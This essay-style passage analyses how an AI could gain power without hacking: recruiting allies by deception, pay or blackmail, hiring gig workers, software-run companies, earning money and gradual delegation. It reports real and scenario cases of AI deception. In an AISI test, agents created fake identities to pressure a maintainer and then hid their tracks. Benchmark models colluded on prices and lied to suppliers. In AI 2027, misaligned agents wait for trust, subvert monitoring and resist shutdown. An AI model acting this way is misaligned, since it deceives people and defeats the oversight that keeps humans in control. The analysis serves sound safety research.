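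Another reader asked what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade people but could not run a civilisation without them. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and take over once the robots were ready. Enough people would have to keep believing that AI was safe until then, however many years that took, despite anyone who argued otherwise.

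## Can an AI turn persuasion, pay or threats into human allies?

A human ally is someone who acts for an AI's goals, knowingly or not, so agreeing with an AI does not by itself make a person its ally. Most takeover plans would need allies to act more than once, do the work competently and keep quiet about it. Participants in the persuasion experiments were asked for no more than a signature or part of a pound.

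An AI doesn't always need people to agree with it, either. In Porto, somebody took an online job that paid €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). The worker didn't need to have an opinion about the client or its plans. An AI could hire people in the same way to collect a parcel or photograph a building.

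### What a recruit has to know

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises as ways AIs could recruit people. AIs could also pay them. These methods differ greatly in how much the recruit has to know, which affects both what the AI can ask for and how easily the scheme leaks.

Someone an AI has deceived may know almost nothing beyond their own task. They think they are working for an ordinary company or helping a colleague, and they keep cooperating because the work looks normal. A strange delivery address, or a client who never appears on video, might make them suspicious enough to call the police.

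An AI can hire people with or without deceiving them. A contractor might know the client is an AI and not mind, as long as the money arrives. But contractors owe the client no loyalty, and a missed payment, a legal worry or a reward from the AI's opponents could turn them into informants. Payments also leave bank records, which investigators can follow even if the contractor says nothing.

Manipulation works on a person's feelings or convictions. The person may know that they are talking to an AI but not what it is trying to achieve, and may think that helping it was their own idea. The effect of a single conversation fades, so the AI would have to stay in touch. Friends and relatives might notice a change in the person and talk them out of helping, and a disillusioned follower could reveal a lot about what the AI was doing.

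A blackmailed person knows that somebody is forcing them to act, but may not know that it is an AI. They have a reason to report it from the first day, so the AI has to make reporting look worse than obeying. It also needs something to threaten them with, such as compromising information, which it might find by hacking or by reading the emails that people have asked it to manage. Karnofsky suggests that threats could win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Such people could do far more for an AI than a hired courier, but they also have lawyers, security staff and easy access to the police.

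An AI that makes a genuine promise has to reveal much more. In Karnofsky's version, the AIs tell people that they will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. The offer appeals only to people who think the AI will win and will keep its word once nobody can force it to. Few would believe this while the AI was weak, and anyone who found the offer appalling could report it. More people would want to join an AI that already looked likely to win, so promises should work better late in a takeover than at the start.

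An AI could limit leaks by telling recruits as little as possible, but an engineer who knows what an AI's weights are would be hard to deceive about the purpose of copying them. The AI could split a suspicious job into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a different person, but somebody would still have to put the pieces together and might work out what they were for.

### AI systems that hire people

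AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people for physical jobs through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

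People still post most of the jobs, as the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for holding up a sign that said an AI had hired them, but an artist, Peter Weiler, had made the offer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings collected in May 2026, of which 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Users or the site choose the labels, and outsiders cannot check them. The 72 agent or bot listings came from 20 account names, and two rival sites had almost no jobs.

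Workers can't tell who is hiring them either. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the site in its first month and found that 99 of its 303 listings came from programs instead of the ordinary web page, yet the site labelled all 99 as human. A person can write such a program, so this does not prove that any AI was acting on its own. The evidence for that was only suggestive. For example, one account had the name of a coding assistant and was offering parts of a larger job.

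An AI would have little trouble finding applicants. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median price of a job was $25. Keeping the workers quiet might be harder, especially if they went unpaid. One reporter spent two days working on the site, earned nothing and wrote about it in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The agents that hire there usually work for a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Investigators would therefore normally have somebody to question about the payments.

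An AI has also hired people for longer jobs. The company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna advertised on ordinary job sites, interviewed people by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. When one applicant asked about the camera, Luna said it was an AI and had no face.

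People arranged much of this. Andon Labs signed the lease, and it is also the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how people at the company reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee. But Luna recruited the staff and then supervised them for months. People will evidently take daily instructions from something they know to be an AI if the job is legal and a company guarantees the wages. This is little evidence of whether they would do so for an AI with no company behind it.

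### Fake identities in a British government test

In July 2026, an AI tried to deceive people into helping it, although nobody had told it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had set seven models a hacking challenge and run it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

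That agent was trying to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent looked up the maintainers, created several fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

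The testers had created the conditions for this by setting the agents a hacking task, letting them use the open internet and switching off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But the agent itself chose to use deception, and some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

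The fake identities were social engineering, used as one step in a cyberattack, so this case does not show an AI gaining power without hacking. But an AI could use the same method to get a contract signed or a rule changed. It could also appear to have human supporters without recruiting any, because a person who hears from several friendly strangers cannot easily tell that one AI is behind them all.

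The maintainer was a difficult target because part of the role was rejecting bad code from strangers. Someone who processes routine orders has less reason to be suspicious. AISI warns that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

### What allies could do in place of hacking

Allies could most easily supply computing power and money, two of the five things that AIs obtain by hacking in the usual stories. Karnofsky imagines AIs giving their allies valuable inventions and instructions for getting rich, and asking them to rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". The authorities would find the arrangement hard to detect because people would officially own everything. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers to run trading strategies.

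An AI cannot run on a rented server unless its weights are copied there. Unless the developer has published the weights, somebody has to copy them. An employee who already had access could do this without breaking into anything, although it would be theft. An employee in charge of monitoring the AI could turn the monitoring off. One well-placed ally could therefore help an AI escape its software controls, which is probably the most valuable thing any single recruit could do. Such help is also among the hardest to get, because the person would have to betray an employer while working beside colleagues who might notice.

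Allies could gather information by visiting places, asking questions or passing on documents they are entitled to read. Mehta and Deshkumar classed 12 of the RentAHuman listings as reconnaissance or verification work, at a median price of $10. A worker hired to take a single photograph would learn little from it about the client's purpose.

Allies would be a poor substitute for hacking if an AI needed to disable equipment around the world. A hacker who finds a flaw in widely used software may reach thousands of machines at once, but a worker at a power station can shut down only that station. Without hacking, the AI would need accomplices in thousands of places, or a few people who command many others, such as coup plotters or a friendly government. It could instead ask its allies to build equipment for it. Karnofsky suggests that people, some unaware of the purpose, might help manufacture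 robots with hidden flaws that could later let AIs take control of them. The AI wouldn't need these flaws if it openly owned the robots.

An AI might also hack first and recruit afterwards. In the more cautious of Karnofsky's two worlds, an AI that has broken into enough servers to copy itself recruits a handful of people, who rent more servers for it. Only the first step of this plan depends on hacking, and a single ally at the AI's developer could make that step unnecessary by copying the weights.

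### Could many recruits keep a secret?

The more people an AI recruits, the greater the chance that one of them gives it away. Suppose each recruit independently has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme. The chance that they all stay silent is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of recruits. People who don't know whom they serve have less to expose, so the chance that any one of them exposes the scheme might be 0.1%.

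| Recruits | All stay silent, at 1% each | All stay silent, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | less than 1% | 61% |

The 1% and 0.1% are invented, and small changes in them can greatly change the result. An AI might combine ten people who know its purpose with 490 who don't. If each insider has a 1% chance of talking and each of the others has a 0.1% chance, there is a 55% chance that everyone stays silent. If each insider's chance of talking is 10%, this falls to 21%. Hiring each of the 490 for one job at RentAHuman's median price would cost about $12,000, so for an AI with some money, the few insiders would probably be a bigger problem than the cost of everyone else.

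The figures also depend on how long the secret has to last. If each recruit has a 1% chance per year of talking, 100 recruits are as likely to keep a secret for five years as 500 recruits are for one. This is a serious problem for a slow takeover, because the extra time that helps the AI gain power also gives every recruit longer to have second thoughts.

Real recruits would not behave independently. They would read the same news, and a report that an AI was secretly hiring people could make hundreds of them suspicious on the same day. If each recruit's odds of talking stay the same, this can make it more likely that none of them talks, because the exposures come together instead of being spread over many occasions. For example, if each of 500 recruits has a 1% chance of talking, and all would talk in exactly the same circumstances, there is a 99% chance that none of them ever does and a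 1% chance that the AI loses them all at once.

Being exposed once might not end the scheme. A person who reported earning €9 for walking in circles would give the police little evidence. Karnofsky thinks people might hesitate to attack even an AI headquarters they had discovered if its full purpose was unclear and it had enough allies and weapons. But a scheme can also be discovered when every recruit stays silent. AISI's security team discovered its agent's activity by noticing unusual data leaving a test system, not through a report from anyone the agent had approached.

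### Winning public sympathy first

An AI could have many supporters without asking them to keep secrets. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay for the forum LessWrong, proposes that an AI might build broad public support before trying to take anything by force. In its scenario, the AI understands people and politics very well but can run only in a few large data centres. If it tried to seize infrastructure and failed, people would shut it down. It could try to win over the few employees who control it, but this might split the company, and a worried government could still step in. The AI would do better to make a shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible.

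The supporters would have different motives. Some might revere the AI, some might think it good for the economy, and others might expect it to win and want a share of the benefits. The AI would design messages that each group could interpret in its own way. As the movement grew, politicians would find it harder to act against the AI without seeming to attack its supporters. Members could join openly, so the calculation about secrecy would not apply to them. The AI would have to hide only its own purpose, and it would not need to tell anyone what that was.

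The campaign to save GPT-4o gives some idea of how strong such support could be. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew the model, which many users found unusually warm, without notice. After protests, it restored the model for paying customers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from that month. Some users compared the change to losing a friend, while others complained that the company had taken away their choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also found several reasons, including emotional trust, the quality of the answers and the right to proper notice. Many campaigners were therefore acting as dissatisfied customers, and might not have defended the model if there had been a serious safety concern.

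Their success did not last. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from its chatbot in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Clubic puts at about 800,000 people. By October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to the Chinese technology site IThome (*下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Just over thirty people had come to a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. Most of those who liked the model enough to keep choosing it did very little to save it, and an AI trying to recruit anyone would face the same gap between opinion and action.

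People organised this campaign, and it is not evidence that GPT-4o was trying to protect itself. But a model could benefit from such loyalty without planning to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern.

Some of the campaigners have asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, so that people could keep running the model without the company. IThome reports that a petition for this had only 472 signatures and that OpenAI has not responded. If a company ever agreed to publish a misaligned AI's weights, anyone with suitable computers could run a copy, and the company could no longer shut down every copy.

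GPT-4o is a weak test of the essay's proposal, because it had no plan and OpenAI had little to lose by disappointing 0.1% of its users. A company would find it much harder to retire a model that most of its customers relied on. The essay's writer is "very uncertain" about the proposal and accepts that it depends on two conditions. First, there would have to be a long period in which AI could influence a whole society but not safely seize infrastructure. Second, one AI would have to be dominant, or close to it, because a rival with a quicker route to power would probably try that route first.

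Another objection is that building a movement could be as risky for the AI as trying to seize infrastructure. The writer replies that people watch for open threats more closely than for gradual changes in their beliefs, and that companies may tolerate manipulation if it keeps customers engaged. OpenAI's behaviour only partly supports the second claim. It brought GPT-4o back when customers complained, but retired it six months later while thousands of them were still asking to keep it.

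## Could an AI gain power by earning and owning?

An AI that could earn money would have no reason to steal it, as AIs do in many takeover stories, and could pay for servers and workers openly. AI systems already do much paid work, but the payments go to the people and companies that run them. To gain power this way, an AI would need to influence how somebody spends its earnings, and those earnings would have to become very large.

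### A population of copies

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more capable than people could become rich because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.

He takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's estimates and imagines a human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 300 million copies at once for another year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

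Each copy could do any job a person can do from a computer, perhaps as well as a highly paid programmer or trader. The copies could spend their earnings on computers to run more copies, and they could research ways to run on less computing power. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using Cotra's figure instead, with everything else unchanged, reduces the population to about 30 million. If a developer reached human-level AI with a hundredth of the training computing power he assumes, the computers left over from training could run only 3 million copies. He notes that using all of Cotra's central estimates would give a larger population than his estimate, but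 at a later date.

Running costs have also become harder to summarise since he wrote in 2022. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing power per task. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models run the same simulated business, each at its highest reasoning setting. They report that the most profitable model cost about $240 to run for six simulated months, while the cheapest cost about $3 and earned about a third as much. These are customer prices, which may not match the computing power used, but they suggest that the number of affordable copies depends greatly on how good a model the work requires.

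Karnofsky also assumes that the copies could find enough profitable work. A new drug needs clinical trials and official approval, and a new machine needs a factory, however many AIs work on the design. A company that suddenly gained a million workers would struggle to organise them. If the copies all offered similar services, prices would fall, while their demand for chips and electricity would raise costs. These objections cast more doubt on how fast the AIs would get rich than on whether they could, because a much smaller population might still earn large sums.

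### Who receives the money

Suppose an AI writes software for a client, who pays $10,000 for it. The AI cannot legally own any of this money. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under today's law, AI systems are themselves the property of the companies that create them, and a contract between an AI and a person is at best unenforceable. The client therefore contracts with a company or a person, who receives the payment.

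An AI that owns nothing might still gain computing power if its work is profitable, because its owner would have a reason to buy more servers and run more copies of it. The owner would still decide what the copies do and when to stop them.

An AI that manages a budget, as Luna did for its shop in San Francisco, has more influence. It could choose suppliers or projects that also served its own goals, as long as the spending looked reasonable to whoever checked the accounts.

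To hold money outside its owner's control, an AI could use a human ally as a nominee, someone who holds property in their own name on another's behalf. The nominee would have all the weaknesses of other recruits, and if the nominee kept the money, the AI could not go to court because it has no legal standing.

### Companies run by software

A company that takes its instructions from software would reduce the need for a loyal nominee. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes a way to create one in the United States. He uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a type of business whose owners are called members and set its rules in an operating agreement. His method has four steps:

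1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The company could then own property, sign contracts, sue and hold shares in other companies, with no person making its decisions. The software would not have to be very intelligent, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer if the company were sued.

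The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let a company continue after its last member left. Bayern replies that the founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, but neither would have a human member. In a post for a University of Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) also describes a company with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree, so in practice nobody could overrule the software.

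Bayern's argument depends on his reading of the statutes, and he accepts that legislatures could change them. But he thinks the method needs to work in only one state. Other states generally recognise a company formed elsewhere and leave its internal arrangements to the law of its home state.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, regards such companies as a serious threat. They would let an AI do business with people who did not know it was in charge. When LoPucki wrote, most American states registered companies without asking who owned them, so the police could not find out from the state who controlled one. Governments also compete to attract companies, and a company that disliked one government's rules could move elsewhere. LoPucki expects software-run companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison an algorithm.

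Bayern's method still requires someone to found the company, and the AI might have to persuade or pay that person to do it. The AI would be asking much less of a founder than of a nominee, who has to stay loyal for years.

The third step is harder if the software is a leading commercial model, because its developer is unlikely to give the weights to another company. Without the weights, the company would have to run the model as an ordinary customer, and the developer could close its account.

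### What the money could buy

Money can replace hacking for most of the five uses. A company could rent or buy servers and pay for information. It could also buy robots and other equipment, which it would control lawfully.

An AI could hire people for physical work. LoPucki quotes Bayern's example of software that runs a network of vending machines. The software hires someone to install or stock a machine, checks that they have done the work, and pays them. Human employees could also open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court for the company.

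LoPucki points out that American companies can spend money on political campaigns, and a software-run company would have the same right. It could support candidates who oppose AI regulation, as companies run by people already do. Voters and rival donors would still limit what it could achieve, but it would not need to hide the spending if it had ordinary commercial reasons for it.

Money alone would not free the AI from its software controls, but a company run by software could try to buy the AI's developer. If it succeeded, it would have legal authority over how the AI is monitored and trained. Buying a leading developer would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government could block the sale.

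### How fast the money could grow

An AI that started with $1 million and doubled its money every four months would have $8 million after a year, just over $1 billion after 40 months, and more than $1 trillion after 80 months. That would be enough to make an offer for a leading AI developer.

The four-month figure is only an illustration. It means growing eightfold every year, which hardly any business can keep up for long. The time needed to reach $1 billion changes a lot under other assumptions:

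| How the money grows | Time from $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 40 months |
| Would double every four months, but an owner takes half the profits | about 68 months |
| Each doubling takes a month longer than the last | 85 months |
| Doubles every year | 10 years |

The third case is more realistic than the first because growth usually slows as a business gets larger. A trader with $1 million can trade without affecting prices, but one with $1 billion often drives prices up when it buys and down when it sells. A business that sells to consumers eventually runs out of new customers nearby.

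An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a few years would find theft more attractive than the slower routes, even if it could eventually earn the same amount honestly.

### AI systems that run businesses

Researchers have begun testing whether AI systems can run a business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which later employed Luna, had AI agents operate a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long periods. The researchers also noted that an ability to acquire capital could be used for harm.

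Andon Labs then worked with Anthropic on tests with real money. In Project Vend, which began in mid-2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco, according to IntuitionLabs. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where one AI ran the business and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000. The AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business failed.

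Later models did much better, at least in simulations. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest or difficult suppliers. In July 2026, Andon Labs described a version where three models ran competing machines on the same San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

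Shi and colleagues set a larger task. They built their simulation from the sales records of a real vending company and gave each AI 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan. All 15 runs ended with a profit after 180 days. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, finished with an average of about 309,000 yuan, so its assets doubled roughly every two months, twice as fast as in the $1 million example.

But in 13 of the 15 runs, the assets grew more slowly in a month near the end than in a month near the start. Money that keeps doubling should grow by more each day. Conditions such as weather and holidays also differed between the two months, so the AIs' decisions may not explain all of the slowdown. The simulation also limited growth, because 20 machines can sell only so much and the AI could not buy more. A real company could expand, but it would have to find new places where people wanted to buy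 snacks.

The AIs also wasted money in ways a careful shopkeeper would not. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in its warehouse and nobody had bought any for weeks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to send someone to a machine that had made about 5 yuan in gross profit since the previous visit. Such mistakes cost little in a small business, and better models will probably make fewer of them.

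### Competition

Even an AI that makes no mistakes needs an advantage over its competitors. Shi and colleagues also tested a program that followed fixed rules for ordering stock and setting prices. It finished with about 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five AI models did. If cheap software can do the work equally well, rivals will use it and prices will fall until little profit remains.

The same applies to more difficult work once several developers sell similar models. An AI that discovers a profitable trading strategy will soon compete with other AIs that have discovered it too. Large and lasting profits would require something rivals could not copy, such as a patent, a much better model or control of scarce equipment.

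AIs could also try to avoid competing with one another. In Andon Labs' test, the models could email each other under false names, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

The agreements failed because each model gained by cheating the others. Copies of one misaligned AI would share a goal, so they would have less reason to cheat and might keep prices high for much longer. They would not need to hack anything, but price-fixing is illegal in many countries, and unusually stable prices could attract investigators.

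### Property rights for AI

Owning property also depends on governments. Courts and police protect a company's bank account and buildings, but a government can withdraw that protection, and people with an army can seize the wealth of an AI that has no army. Bayern notes that officials could regulate or dissolve a software-run company like any other.

Salib and Goldstein think people should give AIs firmer property rights, because the present situation makes violence more likely. They consider AIs that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. The owner of such an AI wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI wants to prevent this. Each side does best by striking first, even though both would be better off at peace. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for harm, they could trade with people instead. A person might provide computing power in return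 for a new medicine, and both sides would lose future trade if they fought.

Their example of a war shows why peace might last. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

The danger is that the AI would use its rights to become rich and then buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it gained more from fighting than from trading. It would need to win with almost no losses and have no use for human work. They also propose rules that AIs would have to obey to keep their rights. One would forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and another would forbid them from improving their own abilities without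 human oversight. Courts would fine an AI for breaking these rules according to how much the violation helped it gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

These rules would work only if the authorities knew which companies AIs controlled. An AI could hide behind an anonymous company of the kind LoPucki describes, and the rules would then restrict only the AIs that identified themselves.

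Peace would also not guarantee that people stayed in control. If the AI's wealth raised its chance of winning the war to 90%, it could expect 72% of all resources from fighting. People could expect only 8%, so they would do better to accept a peaceful division that left them with 10%. Salib and Goldstein's proposal mainly aims to prevent a catastrophic conflict, and it could succeed even if an AI gradually came to own most things and make most of the important decisions.

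### Dependence on AI earnings

A government might hesitate to confiscate an AI's property if the government depended on taxes from AI-run companies. Those taxes could pay for pensions and hospitals, and the companies could employ many voters. Officials would have to weigh the certain loss of revenue and jobs against a harm that might not happen.

LoPucki gives the example of anonymous companies. The United States and 36 other countries agreed that authorities should be able to find out who controls a company. But selling company registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, and states that profit from these sales have resisted reform. By 2018, a bill that would have required owners to identify themselves had been before Congress for nine years. If governments tolerate anonymous companies for the fees, even though criminals use them, they might also tolerate a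 profitable AI whose intentions they doubted.

Salib and Goldstein consider a similar worry, that people might find it hard to take rights away from AIs after granting them. They expect that if some AIs did something frightening, people would unite against them. That may be right, but an AI that earned its money honestly and paid its taxes would give people no frightening act to unite against.

But dependence protects the AI only if nobody else can do its work. A government that seized an AI-run power company could keep the power stations and put people or another developer's AI in charge. The loss would be small if the replacement worked nearly as well. Competition between developers therefore weakens an AI by reducing its profits and making it easier to replace. An AI with no close rival would be in a much stronger position, especially if people had forgotten how to run the business without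 it.

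## Could people hand AI authority through ordinary use?

A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers gives the AI some control over the company's money, and a ministry that lets an AI draft regulations gives it some control over the law. Both are examples of delegation, in which people use lawful, ordinary means to give an AI system the authority to decide or act. An AI that gained enough authority this way would not need to break into anything or earn a fortune first.

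Delegation could lead to gradual disempowerment without any AI planning it, if people handed over one decision after another, each time for a good reason. A misaligned AI could also use delegation deliberately, by doing excellent work, waiting for people to trust it with more, and turning against them once it had enough authority to win.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains why training might produce an AI that waits. Some trained systems might want influence for its own sake. They would also score well, because good work is a reliable way to gain influence, so their scores would not distinguish them from systems that simply wanted to do the job.

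Christiano does not know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while only a narrow range matches what its developers intended. But developers change models gradually. An early influence-seeker might be too unsophisticated to do good work for the sake of later power, and by the time models could, training might already have given them roughly the right goals. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

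Cautious managers could make the problem worse by giving the most responsibility to the AI systems that seem most honest and helpful. The best strategy for any system that aims to gain responsibility would then be to seem honest and helpful. People could use other AIs to check whether a system is pretending, but those AIs might also aim to gain influence, like the AI reviewers in Shulman's scenario.

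At first, the AIs would provide useful services, earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Occasionally, one would fail visibly. Christiano imagines an automated company that runs off with the money, and a law enforcement system that defends itself when people try to decommission it. If people dealt well with these small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An AI that had behaved well only because people could punish it would then have little reason to keep doing so.

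The AIs might not have to conspire. Each could recognise separately that people had become too dependent on AI to respond, and a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could give them all the same opportunity. AIs that had to plan together would need a secret way to communicate, and might have to hack something to get one.

In a quieter version, automated forces ignore an order, as in Shulman's scenario, and so do the systems military leaders would use to respond. But people put the AIs in these systems, so none entered without permission.

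Shulman commented that the post's wording could mislead readers into picturing a takeover without robot armies. He thought the AIs in these scenarios would end up controlling or building military forces that even a united humanity could not defeat. Another commenter expected AI-run companies to merge far more easily than human-run ones. Some countries might then let a single AI run their whole economy to compete with others.

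### The transfers of authority in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a strategy of this kind from month to month. The writers chose 2027 as the most likely single year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AIs, and people keep giving them more authority:

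| Date | What people hand over | Why they do it | Does the AI need to hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From June 2027 | Agent-3 advises OpenBrain on strategy and resources | Its short-term advice has been good | No |
| By September 2027 | Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity | It outperforms people, and managers fear Chinese spies | No |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 stays in use despite signs of misalignment | A Chinese rival is two months behind | No |
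| November 2027 | Agent-5 gets more freedom in business, lobbying and military research | It supplies impressive plans and reassuring evidence | No |
| December 2027 | Senior officials consult Agent-5 for hours every day | It is better than any human adviser | No, though it may blackmail an official |
| 2028 | Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computing power | People almost always accept its recommendations | Perhaps, to defeat the monitoring |
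| 2028 | Agent-5 joins the armed forces and runs new industrial zones | It warns of terrifying Chinese weapons | No |
| 2029 | One AI replaces the American and Chinese systems | Both governments think it will keep the peace | No |
| 2030 | The AI may build on land that people still use | Trillions of dollars are at stake, and it has captured government and media | No |

The story has plenty of hacking elsewhere. China steals the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers and copy itself if it escaped. But Agent-4, which is more capable and definitely misaligned, never tries to escape. It expects people to give it more responsibility if it stays, including the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. It uses that job to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

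Skill at hacking still helps these AIs gain authority. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity because it is so good at hacking, and one attraction of giving Agent-5 more freedom is that it could carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China.

By 2028 the AIs have completely subverted the monitoring system, and this is the step most likely to involve unauthorised access. Agent-5 designed much of the system, and Agent-4, one of the AIs that OpenBrain uses to monitor Agent-5, is secretly cooperating with Agent-5. Neither is hacking, but it would be hacking if Agent-5 altered monitoring software it had no permission to change.

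Agent-5 does not need to be extraordinarily persuasive either. AI 2027 suggests that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many of the people Agent-5 advises already believe it is safe, and they have other things to worry about, such as voters, jobs and China.

The plan nearly fails in October 2027. Researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging the work. Other tools detect it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using it. If two members had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using it. In the second ending, which starts from the same meeting, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.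 So the AIs avoid hacking only because well-informed people make a decision they could easily have made differently.

AI 2027 also assumes that people cannot read the AIs' reasoning. From Agent-3 onwards, the models think in long lists of numbers instead of words. AI 2027 accepts that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the models still reasoned mostly in honest English, and that the story would then be more optimistic.

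In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. In 2030, its successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By then, the successor runs robot factories around the world with official permission, so it does not have to seize them.

### Losing influence without a plan

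Christiano's post also describes a slower failure that doesn't require any AI to be waiting for a chance to take over. AI makes measurable goals easier to reach. If a city tells an AI to reduce reported crime, for example, the AI may find that discouraging complaints works better than preventing crime. People would notice early problems like this and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. People really would be getting richer for a while, and Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

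*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI can do what people do, that need disappears, and people could lose their influence even if every AI followed its instructions.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Companies have to offer things that people want, and people have money to spend because companies need their work. If AIs did most of the work, wages would shrink, customers would have less power over what companies produce, and strikes would achieve little. Companies might also let AIs choose their investments, suppliers and staff, and human preferences would then shape even less of the economy.

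People might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments while AIs directed a growing share of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

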